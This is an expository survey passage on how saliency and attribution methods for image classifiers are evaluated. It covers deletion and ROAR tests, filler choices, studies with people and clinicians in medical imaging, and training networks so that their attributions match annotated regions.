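Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.60 without the words "wonderful" and "loved", and is 0.85 with only those two words. The selection has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 (0.90 − 0.60) and a sufficiency of 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). Confusingly, a good selection has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency. For images, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* by using f(S alone) and 1 − f(x without S), so higher is better for both.

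The two measures separate cases that a single removal score does not distinguish. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, as in the capped sum, each word is sufficient but not necessary, and selecting one gives 0 on both measures. Selecting one word gives 1 on both measures when the model needs both words, as in the product, because each is necessary but not sufficient. A low comprehensiveness may therefore only mean that the text contains repeated evidence for the prediction.

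### Deleted pixels and retrained networks

When a network has been trained only on intact photographs, deleting pixels may lower its output because of the filler that replaces them (the missingness bias described earlier). *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, even though the pixels were chosen without regard to what the network uses. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still in the pictures.

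They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times over.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts in the method's favour.

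Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and an edge-detection filter as controls, neither of which uses the network. The raw gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets and at every level of deletion. Two variants of SmoothGrad, VarGrad and a version that squares the gradients before averaging them, did far better than random.

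These results are weaker evidence against the three basic methods than they seem. Squaring the methods' scores, without any averaging, lifted them slightly above the random ranking. Squaring does not change the order of absolute values, so the original rankings probably kept the signs and put pixels with strongly negative scores last. VarGrad's success is also odd, since it gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero.

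The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a method deletes exactly the pixels of a bird, the new network may recognise the bird from its outline. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, cite a 2022 study that found such leaks and proposed a variant called ROAD to reduce them.

### What a new network can show about the old one

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020) goes further, arguing that ROAR mostly measures how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

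A faithful map of the Fisher-vector model, for example, highlights the source tag on the horse pictures. But a new model trained on the pictures with the tags deleted could learn to recognise the horses themselves and would probably lose little accuracy. The faithful map would then get a poor ROAR score.

Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy very likely means the deleted inputs were informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, the inputs may have been useless or redundant. They expect to detect redundancy by deleting progressively more inputs, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone.

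Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to show how the two tests differ. All 16 features contain a shared disturbance, and only four also contain information about the label. They deleted the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began deleting the informative features. They take this as a reason to retrain.

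However, the original model uses the uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. A new model can do the same with the four informative features alone. Both results are therefore correct, but the early fall in accuracy describes the original model, while the level line describes where the data contain information about the label. The early fall is the relevant result for explaining a particular model.

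### Blurry maps and ROAR

A map that contains no information about the model can also get a good ROAR score. Song and colleagues prove this with an example where the input is two independent coin flips and the label equals the first. Suppose the attributions highlight the first flip for half of the models and the second for the other half. Deleting the highlighted flip then removes the information about the label in only half of the cases. If every attribution is replaced with a map that highlights the first flip, deletion always removes that information, so the ROAR score is perfect even though the map is the same for every model.

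They found a similar effect on photographs of 200 bird species by deleting pixels at random in two ways. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share of the picture deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Deleting a rectangle of pixels can hide a whole head or wing, whereas nearly everything stays visible when the deleted pixels are scattered. Methods that produce smooth, compact maps therefore have an advantage in these tests over methods that produce speckled ones, regardless of how well either kind of map explains the network. This probably accounts for part of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, which tended to delete whole objects in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

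Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses neither the picture nor the network, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though many of the improvements were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

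These experiments show that a better ROAR score is not enough to conclude that a method reveals more about the network. It does not follow that smoothing makes maps worse, because a blurred map may still be more useful for deciding which region to cover.

### The filler decides which method wins

Tests without retraining have to replace deleted inputs with some filler, which brings back the baseline problem. Take the two-pixel model a − b at (1, 0). Integrated Gradients ranks a first with a black baseline and b first with a white one. The deletion scores are as follows.

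| Ranking | Deletion with black | Deletion with white |
|---|---|---|
| a first (black baseline) | 0 | 0.5 |
| b first (white baseline) | 0.5 | 0 |

For every linear model, each ranking gets the best possible score when the test uses the baseline that produced it. Replacing feature i with the baseline value b_i lowers the output by w_i·(x_i − b_i), which is both its occlusion score and its Integrated Gradients score for that baseline. A deletion test repeats the operation that defines occlusion, so it favours occlusion and similar methods when they use the same baseline as the test.

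Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove the zero-filler case for occlusion, RISE, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They also consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of removing it. The expected change in the output is w_i/2, where w_i is the feature's slope, so the best order depends only on the slopes. They conclude that the raw gradient and SmoothGrad do best on this test, but the proof contains a slip. Such noise raises the output when the slope is positive, so reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest deletion score. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking changes with the filler.

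They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fillers, including black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed greatly with the filler, so a researcher could choose a filler that favoured a given method.

Rankings by insertion score were more stable, but for a questionable reason. The insertion curve starts from pure filler, and about 80% of the score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training images. A method scores well if it quickly restores something the network can recognise. Most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. Rankings by the difference between the two scores also changed with the filler.

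Better fillers are hard to find because, in these experiments, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Software that paints in a plausible background can restore the evidence that was deleted. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the software replaces deleted snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead computed an image for each network that brings the activations in its last hidden layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but each network is then tested with a different filler.

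### Comparisons from 2026

Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on four ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 photographs. They report the insertion score minus the deletion score, with a blurred filler for insertion and a black one for deletion. The table shows five of the methods. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Ra-NEM is their own method, which they trained to do well on such curves.

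| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

RISE clearly outperforms Integrated Gradients on VGG16, an older convolutional network, but does clearly worse on ViT, a transformer. Møller and colleagues suspect that smooth maps suit some convolutional networks but not networks that split the image into patches. Their scores are not directly comparable with those in other papers, because the formula they give for the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

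Among methods that integrate gradients along a path, Kim and colleagues found that Spectral Integrated Gradients had the best difference between insertion and deletion scores in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet, this difference was between 0.34 and 0.38, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients had the best difference in one of the other two combinations. It also had a lower, and therefore better, deletion score than Spectral Integrated Gradients on ImageNet with VGG16 (0.029 compared with 0.037).

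Removal methods do not always win deletion tests. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a test on a vision transformer that deleted the highest-ranked 20% of the picture step by step. AttnLRP, the relevance method for transformers, had the best score at 6.43, where lower is better. SmoothGrad scored 7.02, the removal method KernelSHAP 7.50 and the raw gradient 8.08. KernelSHAP may have been too coarse for this test because it rated whole regions, while the test deleted smaller pieces. The paper's own method, when tuned to place relevance on the object, agreed best with human outlines, a measure of plausibility, but scored only 7.48 on deletion.

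The highest insertion scores come from methods that search for them. Gu and colleagues describe a greedy search that divides the picture into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the region that raises the output most, which takes about 4,000 runs of the network per picture. In a test on yes/no questions about images, using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the greedy search had an insertion score of 0.93, while two methods that do not search scored below 0.78.

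Gu and colleagues improved the search by starting it from a good set of regions, which they found by sampling many sets and concentrating on the best ones. For the image classifier ResNet-101, this improved the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. This is unsurprising because the search maximised the output for the regions it kept, without taking into account the output for the rest.

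### When the score becomes the goal

Ra-NEM trains a second network to optimise the curves. This network reads the classifier's hidden layers and produces a score for every pixel. During training, the procedure picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability that the classifier assigns to its original answer. The classifier does not change. After training on 10,000 images, Ra-NEM produces a map in about 0.004 seconds, while RISE takes about 13 seconds.

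One experiment suggests that the second network does not merely learn to exploit the fillers, which was a concern because black and blur were used in both training and evaluation. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on ConvNeXt with noise as the only filler. It scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 it reached with all three, so what it had learned carried over to fillers it had not seen.

They also changed the filler used for scoring on ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM came first each time, but the order below it changed, although they concluded that the ranking of methods was stable. RISE beat Integrated Gradients when noise, black or blur was the only filler, but Integrated Gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253 with blur for insertion and black for deletion, as in the table above.

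A high score for Ra-NEM mainly shows that the training worked. This is useful for learning which pixels are enough to preserve a prediction when the rest are replaced with a given filler, because Ra-NEM is trained to find those pixels. The score is poor evidence about slopes or shares, which are not part of the training objective. An optimiser may also find patterns of kept and filled pixels that resemble the class by themselves, much as black squares made a flatworm look like a crossword.

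The same caution applies to a result from Gu and colleagues, who took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered wrongly and searched for a small set of image regions to show it instead of the whole picture. The model then answered correctly in 255 of 270 cases. This is a useful way to repair answers, but the search selected regions for their effect on the answer, so the success rate is not an independent test of why the model made the original mistakes. Networks with a planted cue would provide such a test, as long as nobody had used the cue to train or tune the attribution method.

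## Studies with people, and saliency maps in medical imaging

Deletion tests don't measure whether a saliency map helps the person reading it. A ranking of pixels can do well on such a test and still be useless to a doctor deciding whether to believe a diagnosis. Researchers have therefore also compared how well people do a task with and without saliency maps, and the results depend heavily on the task.

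### Deciding whether to believe a prediction

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels for photographs. Half worked on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and half on 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most also saw one kind of explanation, such as a heatmap or the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the network's representation. One group saw heatmaps from a separate network that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture, independently of the classifier.

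| Explanation shown | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The differences between the three kinds of heatmap on ImageNet were not statistically significant. On dogs, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbations or the similar photographs than with no explanation. The test was hard because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, half of which contained small alterations designed to mislead it. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on the dogs.

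Heatmaps seemed more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the others by how often they occur in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 55% was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw heatmaps were right about 87% to 89% of the time. That range includes people who saw the heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, so the gain may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the classifier. On dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the corresponding rule, probably because few of them knew the breeds.

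In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one of them, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the Grad-CAM map for the predicted species and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers withheld the species names so that participants had to rely on the map. Participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, they would have been right 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

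In another task, participants saw maps for four candidate species and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked which species the classifier had chosen, they still answered correctly on 53.6% of its mistakes. Participants could therefore learn something from the maps about the classifier's choice, but hardly anything about whether that choice was correct. A faithful map can easily have this effect, since something in the picture did raise the score for the wrong species.

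Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that computes each class score by adding up the values in that class's heatmap. The predicted class is the one whose heatmap has the highest total. Participants identified it from the heatmaps for 50.4% of the correct bird predictions and 30.0% of the wrong ones, so heatmaps can be hard to read by eye even when their values add up exactly to the class scores.

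Participants still liked having explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. These preferences are poor evidence that the explanations help.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts numerically and for hiding information that some methods use. These objections mainly concern methods that compare an image with stored examples, and the multiple-choice results for Grad-CAM do not depend on such ratings. A more relevant limitation is that the participants were not bird experts. Experts might have noticed when a map highlighted a part that does not distinguish the species.

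### Learning to predict what a classifier will do

Maps did help in an experiment that asked people to work out a classifier's rule. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, showed each participant five images with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps. Participants then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps, and went through this procedure three times. Hiding the maps matters because participants could otherwise get the answer from a map without learning how the classifier works.

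Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants in eight groups. One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives people's accuracy with each kind of map divided by their accuracy without one, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

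| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the husky classifier's answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. Prior knowledge of the animals could not explain this difference, because the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures. Maps unrelated to the classifier did not help, so the benefit came from information about the network, unlike in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

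Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not which of their properties matter. Highlighting the snow is enough to reveal the husky classifier's rule. But both fox species have ears, so highlighting an ear doesn't show how the classifier tells them apart, which could be by the ear's shape, size or colour. Consistent with this explanation, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three pairs of classes.

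They also compared these results with deletion scores. Methods with better deletion scores were no more helpful to people and, if anything, slightly less helpful. This shows that a deletion score can't replace an experiment with people. It doesn't show that faithfulness is useless, because deletion scores depend on the filler.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In medicine, the most common test of a saliency map is whether it highlights the area a doctor would mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays as the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree with each other.

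The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. They then measured its overlap with the reference:

intersection over union = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

If the reference covers 100 pixels, the map covers 150 and they share 50, the result is 50/200 = 0.25. The other measure, the hit rate, is the share of cases in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. It penalizes differences in size less. In one of their examples, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest pixel was inside the outline.

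Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower and its hit rate 29.4% lower than those of the second group of radiologists. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower. Performance was worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this, since a typical network reduces a 320-pixel X-ray to 10 by 10 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. But on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

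The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show that overlap can reveal little about faithfulness. Given one X-ray with a device and another without, the network gives the first a higher output about 97% of the time. Yet the brightest pixel of the Grad-CAM map was on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the map is wrong, or the network recognises these X-rays partly by something else, such as other signs that the patient is seriously ill. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate a fault in the method from a fault in the network. Good overlap is equally ambiguous because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, people may assume a network uses an object only because the map highlights it.

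Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a map is useful. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.22 between a heatmap's overlap with the object and people's accuracy, and Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship. Researchers have also compared maps with eye movements instead of outlines. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) found that on one measure Grad-CAM matched five radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. This is evidence only that the maps are plausible, because a network may not use what a radiologist looks at.

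*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* shows how differently the two standards can rank methods. The paper judges the maps from Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a related method that doesn't use gradients, to be among the most focused and clinically interpretable. But in its insertion test on chest X-rays, with blur as the filler, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and Score-CAM 0.491, both below random masks at 0.683. Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.735. The paper advises caution about the test, which is reasonable because such scores depend heavily on the filler, but the clean appearance of the Grad-CAM maps is no reason to dismiss the result.

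### Can a plausible map tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one?

Hospitals that display heatmaps beside diagnoses usually hope that a strange-looking map will warn of an error. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given finding. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

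They measured plausibility by how strongly a map concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the attribution inside the chest region / share of the picture that the region covers

If the chest takes up 60% of the picture and receives 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. For the convolutional network, the median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct findings and false alarms.

To compare warning signals, they calculated how often a correct finding scored higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the training hospital, E reached 0.484 for the convolutional network, while the network's own confidence reached 0.646. In Hanoi, the figures were 0.618 and 0.685. Adding E to a detector based on confidence never raised its figure by more than 0.011 at any hospital. For the convolutional network, adding E made the detector worse in Hanoi, because findings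 with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi.

The arithmetic of Grad-CAM helps to explain the weak result. The convolutional network averages each channel over the grid and then computes the logit z as a weighted sum plus a bias b. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, its map therefore satisfies (up to a constant factor)

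sum of the map = number of grid cells · (z − b)

With 100 cells, a logit of 3 and a bias of 1, the map adds up to 200 whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. A confident false alarm therefore has a strong map, and the evidence usually lies in the chest because most of the X-ray's detail is there. In these data, the location of the evidence rarely distinguished errors from correct findings, although it could have done so even with equal totals.

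The measure is crude, since a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung counts as fully plausible. A radiologist might notice such a mistake, but Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to read the maps. After the 2022 comparison with outlines, the main worry was that maps often missed the disease. Despite this crude measure, the new results suggest that even a map in the right general area gives little reassurance about the diagnosis.

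### Clinicians who decide with and without maps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Most of the studies used attribution methods. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions directly, 23 reported an improvement. But many studies were small (the median was ten clinicians), and an improvement over working without AI may not come from the explanation.

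In one of the studies they count as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans on their own, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The gain after adding the map was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons had had the most practice by then.

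Reading order can also make saliency maps seem more useful than they are. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 lung images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But seeing the same images a second time could have produced both changes even without the maps. A fair comparison would randomise the order or give the maps to a different group.

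Other studies in the review found that explanations did not help or did harm. When researchers gave emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and did not affect trust. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these reported a benefit, and both used systems designed to make clinicians question the AI. In another, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

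### Shortcuts found and shortcuts missed

The source tag on the horse photographs is still a good example of a saliency map revealing a shortcut that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin and colleagues could follow up on the heatmap because they were examining the model, had the whole dataset and could edit the images. The people who worked out the husky classifier's rule were in a similar position, because they saw several predictions and their task was to understand the model.

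Jabbour and colleagues studied how clinicians diagnose individual patients with help from AI, in a randomised trial in 13 American states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

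According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a normal model's predictions with explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed the model's bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To the researchers, who knew about the bias, the explanations correctly showed the model using a shortcut. A clinician looking at a single patient might mistake the same highlighted area for a clue about the illness, or simply trust the prediction.

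The planted-cue experiments also found that maps often look normal when the cue is absent from the picture. A hospital that wants to use maps to find shortcuts would therefore do better to compare many patients' maps before using the model, then edit the suspicious areas of the images and see whether the predictions change.

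## Training a network so that its attributions match a target

Finding a shortcut does not remove it. If a network recognises a disease by a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, its developers can erase the tag from the training images and start again, but it is much harder to erase a cue that is spread over the whole picture. Explanation-guided learning leaves the images as they are and changes the training objective. Someone marks which parts of each input should matter, and training then minimises

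total loss = task loss + λ · explanation loss

The task loss is high when predictions are wrong. The explanation loss, weighted by λ, is high when the network's attributions disagree with the annotation.

### Penalising slopes in the wrong place

The best-known version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Let A_d be 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to an example and 0 otherwise, and let P_y be the probability of the correct class. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss for one example is

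L = −log P_y + λ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log P_k)²

where k runs over all classes. If three pixels have slopes of 2, −1 and 3 and only the third lies in an irrelevant region, the explanation term is 9λ. The loss does not ask for large slopes in the relevant regions. A relevant feature can rightly have a small slope when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope should be.

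Minimising this loss requires gradients of gradients. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and this loss itself contains gradients with respect to the input. Training therefore requires computing how the input gradients change when a weight changes. For f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x) with an active ReLU, the input gradient is v·w, the penalty is λ(vw)², and its derivative with respect to w is 2λv²w. In a deep network, one backward pass computes the input gradients and a second runs back through the calculations of the first, which makes each training step slower.

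Developers usually choose a setting like λ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but those data normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two losses are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their experiments, but with a far larger λ the network did no better than guessing.

They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network correctly classified 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. With a penalty on the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as when it is trained and tested on ordinary digits.

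One variant needs no annotation. It trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and then trains another. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later networks relied on the squares again. A person still has to decide which network makes correct predictions for good reasons.

### Asking for smooth or sparse scores

It can be hard to say which pixels should matter, but people may still expect the scores to form a certain pattern. Erion and colleagues turn such expectations into penalties, which they call attribution priors. For images, they penalise differences between neighbouring pixels' scores:

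Σ_{i,j} |φ_{i+1,j} − φ_{i,j}| + |φ_{i,j+1} − φ_{i,j}|

For medical records, where a few measurements should be enough, they reward unequal scores. With d features and φ̄_i as the average absolute score of feature i, the penalty is

−Σ_i Σ_j |φ̄_i − φ̄_j| / (d · Σ_i φ̄_i)

Two features with average scores of 2 and 2 give a penalty of 0, while scores of 4 and 0 give −1, which is better. A third prior favors similar scores for genes with related functions.

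The scores in these penalties come from expected gradients. Training with Integrated Gradients can take up to 30 times as long as standard training, but expected gradients needs only one more gradient computation per step because the random draws average out over many examples. Completeness also helps, because it requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and its average. If the penalty were on raw slopes instead, a network could satisfy a smoothness penalty by making them all zero.

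On CIFAR-10, the smoothness prior more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images, while the same penalty on raw gradients did not. Accuracy does not depend on how the attribution maps are drawn, so the prior must have changed the network's behaviour. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When Erion and colleagues limited this drop to 1%, robustness improved modestly.

### The four objectives of VisFIS

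Annotations can also be used without computing any attribution. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines both uses of annotations to train networks that answer questions about pictures. The table gives its four objectives in the form that *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses for image classifiers.

| Objective | Picture the network receives | Loss |
|---|---|---|
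| Sufficiency | The object alone on an average-coloured background | −log P_y |
| Uncertainty | The picture with the object covered | Distance of the class probabilities from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | The full picture | Share of the attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | The full picture | 1 − cosine similarity between the attribution map and the object's mask |

If four pixels have attribution shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the first two belong to the object, the invariance loss is 0.2. The cosine similarity with the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) is 0.94, so the alignment loss is 0.06. When the attribution is itself a gradient, training on either loss requires gradients of gradients. Sufficiency and uncertainty need only ordinary training on altered images.

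Earlier research had found that attribution penalties improved accuracy in visual question answering even when the annotations were random, so the improvement could not have come from the content of the annotations. This gave Ying and colleagues a reason to look beyond such penalties. They report that their combination of all four objectives outperformed strong baselines, including on questions that differed from the training data.

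### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

The slope can be zero even when removing the feature changes the output, as with the saturating function. A network can therefore satisfy a slope penalty and still rely on a shortcut.

Let t be 1 if an X-ray carries a hospital's tag and 0 otherwise. We can compare two ways of adding the tag's influence to the logit for a disease.

| Contribution of the tag to the logit | Without the tag (t = 0) | With the tag (t = 1) | Slope at t = 0 | Slope at t = 1 |
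|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(2t − ½) − ReLU(2t − 1½) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second version, which can be built with two hidden units, changes its output only between t = ¼ and t = ¾. It gives the same output as the first on every real X-ray, so erasing the tag still lowers the logit by 1, but the slope penalty falls to zero.

Flat regions inside the network cause the problem here, not the network's certainty about its answer. With two classes, the slope that Ross and colleagues penalise is (1 − 2P) times the slope of the difference between the logits. It is zero when the network is undecided (P = ½), but not when it is certain. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, and Erion and colleagues give saturation as a reason for penalising complete scores instead. Integrated Gradients with a tag-free baseline would give the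 tag in the second version a score of 1.

A network can also keep the shortcut while satisfying a penalty on the share of attribution outside the object, as in the invariance objective. The share falls if the slopes inside the object grow, even if the tag's effect on the logit stays the same. These arguments show only that such a solution is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to it.

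### Three kinds of shortcut under control

Dembinsky and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), tested the four objectives on pictures they made by pasting small images of clothing onto photographs. They trained two networks to name the garment: a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Each training set contained 20,000 pictures with one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background whose subject was paired with the label, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures.

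The main test used pictures with random shortcuts. Training on foreground-only views (sufficiency) raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The attribution penalties (invariance and alignment) raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points. The 1.6 points may overstate the gain, because the researchers picked the best of five values of λ by accuracy on this same test.

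The sufficiency objective helped most when the shortcut was the square or a strongly predictive background, since keeping only the garment removes both. It helped less with the tint, which also colours the garment. Without a shortcut in the training data, no objective improved accuracy noticeably. Combining all four objectives did not reliably preserve the gains of the best one, though the researchers did not tune the combination separately.

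They also showed the networks pictures containing only the garment or only the shortcut. Sufficiency training produced the clearest shift towards the garment. Part of this shift is expected because the garment-only test pictures have the same average-coloured background as the sufficiency training pictures. The better accuracy on full pictures with random shortcuts is stronger evidence.

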